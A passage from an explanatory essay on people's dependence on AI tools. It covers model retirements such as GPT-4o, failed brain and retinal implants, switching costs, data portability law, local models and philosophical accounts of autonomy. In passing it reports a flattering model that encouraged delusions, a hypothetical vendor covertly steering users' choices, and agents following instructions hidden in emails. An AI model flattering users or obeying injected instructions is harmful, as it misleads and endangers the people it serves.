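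Some users valued these services for reasons other than romance. A young designer told the Associated Press that AI had given her someone to turn to when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her age (ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026)). Just Security notes that some parents were relieved. Journalists look for striking cases, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common either reaction was among Doubao's 382 million monthly users.

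### Why vendors withdraw tools

The law only partly explains these withdrawals. Italy's authority was worried about Italians' data and about children seeing sexual content, but Luka responded by removing a feature for adults worldwide. The Chinese rules ban virtual partners only for minors, and ByteDance still offers AI characters in Maoxiang. The rules even encourage companionship services for older people, according to the full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese. OpenAI responded more narrowly in Italy, blocking ChatGPT only where the order applied.

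Still, a company has reasons to do more than a rule strictly requires. It can't reliably tell who is a minor, and it may not know when a regulator will decide that a chatbot caters to users "excessively". The Chinese rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for Alibaba, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much stronger reason for caution.

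Safety can be a reason to withdraw a tool even when no regulator is involved. OpenAI had already had to undo the flattery update to GPT-4o, and it described GPT-5 as an improvement in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If a model harms some people by encouraging their delusions, a long farewell period exposes them to it for longer. Letting users revert to the old version, which eased mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, would also bring back the harm. The Chinese rules address this problem. They require advance notice when a service ends, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible, but they also require companies that find a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service.

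Cost was more prominent in OpenAI's case for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. It had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Since then, it had given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so it considered the replacement ready. The argument is reasonable, because a company that had to run every old model for as long as anyone wanted it would have fewer computers and engineers for its other users.

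The 0.1% figure is limited as evidence, however, because low use partly reflected OpenAI's own decisions. The company had replaced GPT-4o as the default, limited it to paying users, and since September 2025 had sometimes switched sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining users depended on the model, and people who select an old model every day are probably those who depend on it most.

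None of these reasons explains the lack of notice in August 2025. OpenAI chose GPT-5's launch date and could have announced GPT-4o's removal weeks earlier. It has since given users 30 days' notice for one retirement in 2026 and 90 for another (OpenAI).

### Users' accounts as testimony or as symptoms

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% still meant an estimated 800,000 people, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026). Bye and Kuhlmann complain that institutions and commentators used these users' accounts as evidence of dangerous dependency and of a mistaken belief that the model was like a person, rather than treating the users as witnesses who could explain what they had lost.

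If an institution presumes that people who form relationships with AI systems are confused, a user's objection that the relationship was valuable seems to confirm the presumption. Users must then prove that they are competent before anyone listens to them, when normally the burden of proof would be on whoever wants to override their account of their own experience. Bye and Kuhlmann think this falls hardest on people whose judgement institutions already distrust, such as neurodivergent users. They argue that some of these people would have nobody to talk to without an AI system.

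*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps supports reading the protest over GPT-4o as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But users can grieve and still judge the loss accurately, just as someone who loses a business partner may be heartbroken and also right that the business will suffer. The user who wrote about Rui was right on a technical point, since the character's behaviour did depend on the underlying model. Other people were rude, including an OpenAI employee who wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", in a post that later disappeared. About 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to descriptions of users as deluded, addicted or fake.

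Bye and Kuhlmann accept that the dangers are real, especially for children and people in crisis, that companies profit from attachment, and that some caution is warranted. They compare AI systems with drugs that can cause dependence. Most patients who take such a drug don't become dependent, so doctors assess each patient rather than presume that all of them are compromised.

The comparison is helpful, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, because doctors meet their patients while a vendor with hundreds of millions of users has to rely on automated guesses about who is vulnerable. A wrong guess may lead to a death, so it may be better to withdraw a model from everyone, including the many people it did not harm.

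Users also know better what they miss than whether a product was good for them, particularly one that has been agreeing with them for months. Chen said that her character had kept her stuck and that she would happily pay to have it back. Taking her seriously means believing both statements, but neither determines what ByteDance should have done. Her account would still have been useful in deciding how to carry out the withdrawal, because she needed help with leaving, and a notice period gives people a chance to look for that help.

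### Implants whose makers failed

Users of medical implants can lose a tool that is inside their bodies. The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave crude artificial vision to people whose retinas no longer worked. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that could help them find a doorway or follow a kerb. More than 350 people had the implant when Second Sight stopped supporting it.

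In February 2022, the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the consequences in *IEEE Spectrum*. Second Sight had stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly gone bankrupt in 2020. Nobody switched the implants off, but the company could no longer repair broken glasses or processors, so users had to look for spare parts. The implant could also complicate an MRI scan, and users had difficulty getting advice because the company had dismissed most of its staff.

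In 2010, a woman in Australia with severe epilepsy joined a trial of a brain implant made by the company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. The device gave her the confidence to do things she had always avoided. When NeuroVista ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant, but surgeons eventually removed it. In a 2023 paper, the ethicists Frederic Gilbert and Marcello Ienca and the neurologist Mark Cook report that she had felt herself become one with the device and that she mourned the loss of part of herself after its removal.

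Both companies stopped running their products because they had run out of money. That is a better reason for withdrawing a product than a scheduled launch, but it doesn't help the patient, and an AI company can run out of money too.

### Does it matter that the part is inside the skull?

Removing the seizure device required surgery, but deleting GPT-4o didn't. This difference is important because people have a strong claim against anyone cutting into them without their free consent. But that claim doesn't depend on whether the device helps the person think, since it would be just as strong if a bankrupt manufacturer wanted to take back an artificial hip.

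The Argus II is a better test, since nobody operated on its users to take it away. Second Sight's failure still seems worse than the retirement of GPT-4o. Argus II users had undergone surgery to get the device, lost a kind of sight that no rival could supply, and still had dead hardware in their eyes. Only the dead hardware depends on the device being in the body. The other two reasons concern how much people gave up for a tool and whether they can replace it, and both could apply to a tool outside the body.

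Suppose the woman in Australia had received the same warnings from a wristband, and the company had switched off its servers. She would have been exactly as unsafe as she was after the operation. By the parity principle, if the warnings were part of her thinking when they came from the implant, they would also be part of it when they came from the wristband. Someone who holds the embedded view would deny that either device was part of her mind, but could still say that the company had taken away the same protection. So for the loss of ability, whether the device is inside the skull seems to make no moral difference of its own. Its being there is just a good sign that the person relies on it constantly, has no spare, and can't get at it to fix it.

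In *Relational equality for extended minds*, the philosopher Matilda Carter (2025) separates two interests that help explain what remains. The first is everyone's interest in surroundings that support their thinking when that support serves their own aims. Carter was worse off when she broke the smartwatch that reminded her of appointments, but hardly noticed when the social network Bebo closed, although it held records of her teenage years. People have this interest whether or not tools are ever part of a mind, and it covers most of what Marta would lose if she lost access to ChatGPT.

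People whose minds do extend into a device have a further interest, in what Carter calls extended mental authenticity. Destroying Otto's notebook deprives him of useful addresses and also destroys part of who he is. On this account, the skull matters mainly because it protects what is inside it. Someone whose mind is partly outside the skull is more exposed to theft and tampering, but the outside part is no less theirs. Carter doesn't claim that keeping such a part is always good for a person. In an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man who can't stop brooding over his memories cuts out the implant that lets him replay them. Carter thinks that removing it destroys part of the man's mind and is in his interest.

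Carter's second interest fits the woman with epilepsy well, since she said she had lost part of herself, but it fits the mourners of GPT-4o and Replika much less well. They usually described losing a friend or a partner, which means losing someone else rather than part of themselves. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call such a relationship a collaboration, not an extended person. The users who grieved most may therefore have the weakest claim that the company removed part of their mind. Marta would hardly grieve at all, but she has a stronger claim if the sesame note was among her beliefs.

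## Why is it hard to leave, and what can a user take along?

If Marta dislikes what OpenAI does with ChatGPT, she can switch to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which also plan menus. The risk of losing her gives OpenAI a reason to treat her well, but only if she can switch without too much trouble.

### The price of moving

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with products such as bank accounts, printers and office software. As Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), customers face a switching cost whenever they have made an investment specific to their current seller that they would have to repeat with a new one. For example, someone who has spent months learning one software package has to start again with the next.

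Marta will stay with her present tool, A, instead of moving to a rival, B, if

v_A − p_A ≥ v_B − p_B − s

where v is what a tool is worth to her over some period, p is what she pays for it over that period, and s is her switching cost. If the two tools are equally good deals, the vendor of A can worsen its terms by anything up to s before she gains by leaving.

Suppose ChatGPT and its rival are each worth $60 a month to Marta, each costs $20, and she looks one year ahead. Either tool would leave her $480 better off over the year. Moving would take her six hours, which she values at $30 an hour, so s is $180. OpenAI could take up to that much from her in a year, either by raising the price from $20 to $35 a month or by letting its answers become worth $15 a month less to her. The next table shows what she does if OpenAI changes nothing and the rival improves at the same price.

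| Rival's value per month | Gain from moving, over a year | Gain after the $180 cost | What Marta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | −$180 | Stays, and misses nothing |
| $70 | $120 | −$60 | Stays, although the rival is better |
| $80 | $240 | $60 | Leaves |

Marta is locked in only when the rival is worth $70, because in that case she would leave if moving were free. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) remark in *Coordination and Lock-In* that lock-in is "seldom absolute", and a good enough rival will always overcome it.

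Whether moving is worth $180 depends a lot on how far ahead Marta looks. Over two years, that is $7.50 a month, but over six months it is $30. If the best assistant changes every few months, she may doubt that she would stay with a new one long enough to recover the cost of moving, which makes it easier for OpenAI to keep her. But a market that changes that fast also produces better rivals more often.

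The comparison also depends on what Marta knows. If the answers get worse and she doesn't notice, OpenAI can take more than $180. Some people also want something that no rival has. The user who missed Rui, the character that ran on GPT-4o, had a low v_B rather than a high s, so better tools for moving data would not have helped.

Lock-in can be a fair deal for customers. Companies compete for them beforehand, often with low introductory prices, and in the simplest models the early savings exactly offset the high prices that follow. Marta may have had a year of free service before she paid anything. But Klemperer says this usually works less well in practice. Most models predict that switching costs raise profits and make society worse off, though he found little convincing evidence from real markets. The bargain also works best if customers can foresee what they will pay later, and Marta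 can't learn from OpenAI's terms how good the answers will be next year.

### What the switching cost consists of

Marta might spend two of her six hours moving and checking her stored memory, three learning how the new assistant behaves, and one reconnecting her accounts.

The stored memory grows with use. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, describe a "context flywheel" that can make switching harder when the accumulated data can't leave the platform. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that a company's lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individual users over time, not just from having a large network of them. The memory also makes ChatGPT more useful to Marta, who would want any assistant to know about Mr Linden and sesame.

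Marta has also learned ways of working, some of which, such as giving the budget before asking for a menu, will help with any assistant. Others deal with ChatGPT's particular faults, and she will discover Claude's faults only when they cause her problems. OpenAI makes some of this knowledge obsolete whenever it changes the model, so she has less useful knowledge to lose if she leaves just after a big update.

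Then there are the accounts she has connected, such as her calendar, her email and a supplier's ordering page.

Unlike all of these, any loss of skill would be a problem for Marta only if she gave up AI altogether. People in several experiments did worse unaided after using AI, and she may have become worse at planning menus alone. But Claude will do what ChatGPT did if she switches.

Suppose the $60 a month is how much more she values ChatGPT than planning menus herself with her old skill, and that regaining that skill would take ten hours of practice, worth $300. She would then give up AI only if OpenAI's terms worsened by more than $780 a year, which is the $480 she now gains plus the $300. If she still had her old skill, she would give it up once they worsened by more than $480. In both cases she would switch to an equally good rival once they worsened by more than $180. The loss of skill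 therefore gives AI vendors as a group more power over their users, but gives OpenAI no advantage over Anthropic. This shared power matters if all the vendors make the same change, such as adding advertisements, or if a government blocks them all.

### Moving memory and past conversations

Moving memory from one assistant to another is mostly copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt. The user pastes it into the old assistant to request everything it has stored or learned about them, in their own words where possible and without summaries. The user then pastes the result into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Before pasting the result, Marta can delete anything she doesn't want Anthropic to have.

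Information can get lost during the transfer. The old assistant writes the list, so it may be incomplete. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests setting ChatGPT to its "Thinking" mode first to get a more thorough summary, which would make no difference if ChatGPT simply copied what it had stored. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The sesame note would probably transfer because it concerns a customer, but Marta should check.

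According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can also download their whole chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude, upload them in files of up to 5 gigabytes, and continue the old conversations in Gemini. In *Make the switch*, Google's announcement of these tools, Sanglaji (2026) concedes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". As of April 2026, Google didn't offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where people have a legal right to move their data. Google may also use the imported chats to train its models. Marta would be giving her data to a second company, and OpenAI would still have its copy until she deleted it.

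Even a move between two ChatGPT accounts is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, users can upload an exported file for ChatGPT to consult, but this doesn't recreate the old chats. Klemperer notes that compatibility often cancels the advantage of already having many customers. OpenAI could lose the most from this, so it probably has less reason than its rivals to make moving easy.

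The Data Transfer Initiative works with technology companies on tools for moving personal data. *The shifting locus of AI portability*, which the organisation published in September 2026, called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete". The organisation's *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format it has published for chat histories, which would let one service read another's files without guesswork.

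Ways of working are partly portable too. Zhao reports that more than two dozen AI platforms, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, support a shared standard for "skills", files that describe how to do a particular job. Marta could write down how she builds a menu, from asking about allergies to working out the cost per guest, and load the file into any assistant that supports the standard. In a benchmark of 84 tasks that Zhao cites, skills written by experts raised the share of tasks that AI agents completed by 16 to 23 percentage points. But a skill file only covers how Marta works, so she would still have to learn when to distrust the assistant.

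### What European law adds

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it on to another. They can also have the first company send the data directly where this is technically feasible. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that companies let users download their data but direct transfer is still rare, and argues that technology is unlikely to still be the obstacle.

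The right covers what Marta typed and the notes about herself that she asked for. It probably doesn't cover the notes that ChatGPT's software inferred, because Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that people haven't "provided" what a company infers about them. It may not cover the sesame note either, since Article 20 applies to data about the person making the request, and this note is about Mr Linden. But the authorities read that condition generously. For example, they say phone customers should get their call records even though these include other people's details, so Marta would have a good case. However, Article 20 doesn't require the next company to accept the data she brings.

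The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers of "data processing services" to help customers move to a competitor, and bans switching charges from January 2027. It covers a service's output and the customer's input, so it might include the inferred notes that Article 20 leaves out. However, legislators wrote these rules mainly for cloud computing, and it is unclear how far they apply to a personal chatbot subscription. The ban on charges wouldn't help Marta in any case, because the work of moving, not a fee, keeps her from leaving.

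The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes stricter duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses need in order to reach customers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* (2026) lists seven, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the law has made it easy for people to take their data out of services such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The Commission decided not to revise the law, but said it would assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the law.

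The definition of that category, which the law firm Hausfeld quotes in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, covers software that processes requests and, based on them, "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. Legislators had Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in mind. A chatbot that only writes menus may fall outside the definition, but one that also orders the ingredients seems to fit it well. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that by June 2026 large technology companies were telling EU officials how many people used their assistants. The campaign group Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

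The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a very large search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports, but none of them helps a user move to another service.

Someone who leaves Gemini for a rival assistant may lose things that only Gemini can do on their phone. The DMA may soon change this. In July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give other companies' assistants, by June 2027, the same access to Android's system features that Gemini has, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). About 60% of smartphones in the EU run Android, as TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants* (2026) notes.

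| Part of the cost | Vendors' own tools | GDPR, Article 20 | Data Act | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and past chats | Can move most of it as text | Covers what the user provided, probably not what the software inferred | Might cover both, if it applies | Covers gatekeepers' designated services |
| Ways of working | Can move written instructions and skills | Covers only text the user provided | Might cover the same text | Little effect |
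| Connected accounts | User reconnects each one | Doesn't transfer permissions | Little effect | Equal access on Android from June 2027 |
| Faded skill | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Agents connected to a user's accounts

Connected accounts used to be a small part of what made leaving hard, but companies now sell personal agents that act through them. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse.

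Suppose Marta lets such an agent order ingredients, answer customers and manage her calendar. If she leaves, her email and calendar stay where they are, because other companies hold them. She has to give the new agent access to each account and withdraw the old agent's access, which doesn't take long. It is harder to move the information the old agent has built up, such as which orders are still waiting for a reply, which supplier wants payment on delivery, and how much the agent may spend without asking her.

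The Data Transfer Initiative describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that holds the agent's memory, tools, files and limits on what it may do. Chat histories are stored in a known place and fit a tidy format, but the personal data that customises an agent is often richer, and it is much less clear where it is stored. When one company supplies both the model and the harness, the data is harder to separate from the service, but regulators have a single company to hold responsible.

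Open standards can make reconnecting easier. Moure and colleagues recommend the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced as a common way to link AI systems to other software. If Marta's fish supplier supports the protocol, any assistant that also supports it can place her orders. Moure and colleagues think the protocol could also carry memory and conversation history from one assistant to another.

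Mistakes during a move can do more harm with an agent. If a chatbot lacks a note, Marta gets a bad draft and corrects it, but a new agent that lacks the instruction to ask before spending more than $200 may spend the money before she finds out. She would have to supervise it closely at first. If that took another twelve hours, her switching cost would triple to $540, and OpenAI could worsen its terms by $45 a month instead of $15.

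Making data easier to transfer can also make it easier to steal. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists a lack of trust between services as a barrier, along with poor usability and incompatible systems. Some of this distrust is sensible, because a thief could get a user's whole history from a service that sends it to anyone who asks. The Data Transfer Initiative therefore runs a registry that vets companies before they receive people's data.

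### Running a model on one's own machine

Marta could also do without a vendor. Carter recalls that people once bought complete software packages and kept their documents on their own devices, so they had little to do with the seller afterwards. Now they often have to keep paying, and they depend on the company staying in business. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, partly restores the older arrangement. If Marta runs a copy offline, no company can retrain it, put advertisements in it, read her chats or withdraw it.

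*The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) discusses a more ambitious proposal by the philosopher Seth Lazar. He argues that highly capable agents could serve as "Universal Intermediaries" between people and digital technology if they can run locally and fully under their users' control. Marta's agent would deal with search engines, shops and social networks for her, and would choose what to show her according to her wishes instead of the companies'. People could then govern their own dealings with these services, which Lazar says is impossible with today's centralised technology. He thinks removing private companies from this role would be "significant moral progress", although people would still need to coordinate with one another. Stronge suggests that governments should promote such agents.

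People can already run their own assistant with the open-source OpenClaw, which Zhao says keeps its memory on the user's machine and connects to more than fifty services. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best hosted ones. That gap hardly matters for planning menus, since Marta was happy with the hosted models of a year ago.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's working memory can hold. Marta would have to use a much smaller and weaker model or rent a larger computer. If she rented, a company could again read her chats or cut her off. But several companies can host the same open-weight model, so she could change hosts and keep the model she was used to.

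She could also keep only the harness at home and rent the model, which OpenClaw allows. The model's vendor could still read whatever she sent and change how the model answers, but her memory, instructions and permissions would stay on her own machine when she switched models. For most people this is probably better than running everything themselves, because they avoid much of the difficulty of switching and can still use the best models.

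In both cases Marta takes over work that OpenAI now does for her. She has to install updates, make backups and replace the model when its knowledge of food safety rules becomes outdated. Security is the most serious problem. The Data Transfer Initiative calls it "wildly insecure" to give OpenClaw all of one's files and passwords, as many people do. It reports that Willison considers this the technical development most likely to lead to a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. A stranger's email could contain hidden instructions that the agent follows. Hosted agents have this weakness too, but their vendors employ people to look for such attacks.

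A local model would free Marta from the vendor, but she would still depend on the tool. A weaker model makes more mistakes, and she has to know how to plan a menu to catch them. Her faded skill could therefore become a serious problem if she moves to a small model on her laptop, even though it makes no difference when she moves from ChatGPT to Claude.

### Does competition already keep lock-in low?

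Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* says that no significant lock-in currently prevents people from switching. ChatGPT had most of the market by most measures, but Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's AI tools all had large and growing numbers of users. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative observed that people were choosing assistants for the companies' values rather than performance, sometimes in quick reaction to news, which suggests that these users were not very locked in.

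Using several assistants makes it easier to leave any one of them. A person who plans menus with ChatGPT and writes letters with Claude already knows the faults of both, and can move their work over one task at a time. Free plans keep the cost low, but splitting work this way gives each assistant information about only part of what the person does. Market shares and account numbers don't show how common this is, because someone with two assistants appears in both companies' figures. The most relevant number would be the share of people who regularly use two assistants for the same kind of work, since they could stop using either one right away.

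The view that lock-in is low seems right for chatbots, because Marta would mainly have to move text and several companies are eager to help her. It is less convincing for agents with access to people's accounts, which are newer and harder to move. Low lock-in may also not last. Tech Policy Press itself expects that these expensive services will eventually have to deliver returns, and says many people consider future lock-in plausible. Klemperer's account suggests that companies would offer generous terms while they are still competing for customers they hope to keep.

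People who can leave easily also protect those who can't, as long as everyone gets the same terms. Klemperer explains that a company with a single price has to compromise, because a price high enough to exploit its locked-in customers would put off new ones. The protection is weaker if the company can tell the two groups apart. An AI vendor is well placed to do this because it stores each user's memory and can see how often they rely on it. It could, for example, offer discounts only to people who seem likely to leave, which would exclude Marta because she has a year of notes about her customers.

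## Does depending on a company's tool make a person less autonomous?

Marta would put up with quite a lot from OpenAI before she left, because leaving would take time and money. OpenAI may never take advantage of this. Whether she is less autonomous even then depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about that.

An autonomous person governs themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are really their own. A company that runs a thinking tool can affect both, since it may influence what Marta wants to cook and whether she can plan it.

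Three imaginary vendors help show where the accounts differ. Each runs the assistant Marta uses to plan her menus, and all three would be equally hard to leave.

- The steering vendor takes money from a fish wholesaler. In return, it has added a standing instruction that makes the menus favour the wholesaler's products, and Marta doesn't know.
- The kindly vendor could add the same instruction this afternoon, and nobody would stop it or find out. It never does, because its managers think it would be wrong.
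- The bound vendor has the same technical ability, but the law forbids paid steering, outside auditors read the standing instructions, and Marta could sue.

The kindly vendor and the bound vendor give her exactly the same menus.

### Would she repudiate it?

The philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy starts from a person's own attitudes. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes his five conditions for being autonomous with respect to a value. Two require competence, meaning that the person can act effectively on the value and reflect on it critically. Together, the other three require that she would not feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it in a variety of situations, knowing how she had come to hold it and with nothing distorting her reflection. Christman describes alienation as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it".

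Christman's test concerns a person's basic values, and a liking for one wholesaler's sea bass is hardly a basic value. But philosophers also apply the test to small preferences. Matilda Carter, who writes on extended minds and equality, imagines a hypnotist who makes someone prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate. The preference does no obvious harm, yet something seems wrong if the person would be deeply alienated from it on reflection.

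After a year with the steering vendor, Marta thinks of the wholesaler's fish as the natural choice. If she learned why, she would probably be furious and want to be rid of the habit. If so, she is not autonomous in this respect by Christman's test, even though she feels no constraint now. It matters that the test assumes she knows the history, because asking people how they feel about their opinions would miss most influence of this kind. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

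Marta might instead not mind, because the fish is fresh and the price is fair, and then her preference passes the test. Quante thinks the test may be too lenient. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If only deep alienation counts, people fail only when they are too divided to present a reasonably settled self to others, and paid placement of fish would not divide anyone that much. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also finds merely hypothetical reflection too weak a requirement.

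A further difficulty is that people use these tools to reflect. If Marta asks her assistant whether she has been neglecting her other suppliers, the vendor that is steering her also influences the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that manipulation may taint people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves. Christman's condition about distortion excludes reflection tainted in this way. But Marta may then be unable to find out whether she would pass the test unless she puts the assistant away and talks to another caterer.

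With the kindly vendor, Marta easily passes Christman's test. Her tastes grew out of her own cooking and her customers' comments, and if she traced their history she would find nothing that the vendor had done to them. An unused power isn't part of any preference's history. She might resent the dependence itself, and the test can take account of this, because people can be alienated from their social situation as well as from a desire. But the result would then depend on her temperament, since a more easygoing caterer with the same vendor would pass.

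### Self-trust and control over one's life

Relational accounts of autonomy come from feminist philosophers, many of whom rejected the idea that an autonomous person must be self-sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides these accounts into two groups. On causal accounts, relationships and social conditions help or hinder the abilities people need to be autonomous. On constitutive accounts, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person can lack autonomy even if nothing is wrong with how they think.

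In her causal account of autonomy, Trudy Govier argues that people can reflect on their own judgement only if they have self-trust, a basic confidence in their own competence. Others can damage this confidence, and a software company could do so without meaning to. Clowes and colleagues describe Anna, an architect whose confidence in her abilities depends on long practice with one design program. After a radical upgrade, she may doubt abilities she used to be sure of. She still has her old values and would reject none of them, but on Govier's account she may have become less autonomous.

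Carolyn McLeod adds that the self-trust has to be justified, so people who overestimate their competence lack the kind that autonomy requires. This is relevant to Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people with an AI assistant were more confident even though it was wrong about half the time. It also applies to Marta's trainee if she wrongly believes she could plan a wedding menu alone. She would have the same problem if the vendor were honest or the model ran on her own laptop, so this is the clearest way in which dependence itself can make someone less autonomous. A trainee can avoid the problem by knowing exactly what she can't do alone.

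Marina Oshana's constitutive account is more demanding. She holds that people are autonomous only if they actually have power and authority over the matters most important to their lives. Even a contented serf isn't autonomous, because the lord controls the serf's everyday affairs. Marta's menu planner doesn't give a company that kind of control over her. But suppose an AI agent answers someone's letters, manages their money and decides which of their doctor's messages they see. Oshana says of a woman living under severe restrictions that her plans continue only "because of the will of another", and this might be true of the agent's user even if the vendor never interfered. Her account can therefore support an objection to the kindly vendor, but only when the dependence is close to total.

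Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that accounts like Oshana's fail to limit paternalism, which is one of the main purposes of the concept of autonomy. If people's circumstances are enough to make them non-autonomous, anyone who wants to overrule them can cite those circumstances as a justification. Something similar happened to users of GPT-4o when commentators treated their protests as symptoms. Other philosophers correctly reply that one can say a person lacks autonomy without disrespecting them, but a company could still use that description to justify ignoring its most dependent users.

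### The kindly boss

Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination goes back to the Roman republic, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering in a person's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it (which includes deception and manipulation), or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it.

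Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes. She speaks with the employer's permission, so she has latitude but not liberty. Pettit gave Persuasion a historical case from the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to tax them as it wished. The colonists complained that they still had a boss, even if it was a "kindly boss".

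On this account, the steering vendor interferes with Marta by misrepresenting her options, while the kindly vendor dominates her without interfering. Christman's test concerns where her motives came from, and accounts based on self-trust concern her confidence and competence, all of which are the same with the kindly vendor as with the bound one. The two vendors differ only in what they could do if they changed their minds, which is what non-domination is about.

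Pettit's account is about freedom, but Garnett makes a similar claim about autonomy in *The Autonomous Life*. He holds that a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their will. He argues that legal protection, a sense of one's own worth and the ability to reflect critically all matter because each makes subjection harder. By this standard, Marta is more autonomous with the bound vendor than with the kindly one, even though her menus and thoughts are the same with both.

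| | With the steering vendor | With the kindly vendor | With the bound vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman's test | Less autonomous, if she would repudiate her taste for the fish | Less autonomous only if she would repudiate the dependence | Same as with the kindly vendor |
| Self-trust | Depends on whether her confidence is intact and justified | Depends on the same thing | Depends on the same thing |
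| Oshana's control over one's life | Less autonomous, if the tool runs most of her life | Less autonomous, if the tool runs most of her life | Probably not, if she can enforce her authority |
| Non-domination | Less free | Less free | Free enough, if the rules work |

Pettit is most concerned with domination in the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs and communicating with others. He does not consider every dominated choice serious. Choosing between two fish suppliers is a small part of managing one's affairs. An assistant that keeps Marta's accounts and drafts all her letters affects much more of how she manages her affairs and communicates.

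Pettit also asks for only enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He allows that social norms, or the prospect of losing others' esteem, may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful without a law.

The kindly vendor would have a reputation to protect, and reputation does restrain these companies, as the outcry over Fable 5's hidden restriction showed. So does the risk of losing customers. But both checks work only when people notice. A slight preference for one wholesaler, spread over thousands of menus that each have one reader, could continue unnoticed for years, so a rule against steering would do little for Marta unless somebody inspected the standing instructions.

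### Landlords and tenants

Carter combines Christman's test with the concern about domination. She starts from the two interests she distinguishes, one in surroundings that support people's thinking and the other in extended mental authenticity. Her argument then has three steps:

1. Christman's test explains what authenticity requires. Otto is worse off if his notebook comes to contain things he would deeply repudiate.
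2. Both interests are core interests, which means that everyone shares them and that they are fundamental to being a person. Carter also has an interest in how well *Doctor Who* is written, but it carries almost no moral weight. Core interests, like those in life and physical safety, nearly always carry a lot.
3. People treat one another as equals only if they give each other's core interests due weight. Domination and exploitation are incompatible with this, and are worse when core interests are at stake.

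She applies this first to renting a home. A home contains many of the things people think with, and the philosopher Cara Nine argues that a whole home can be part of someone's extended mind. People often find it hard to think clearly for some time after moving house, even if they lost nothing in the move. Tenants arrange the things they think with in a space they don't own, so they depend on a landlord's continued willingness to rent it to them.

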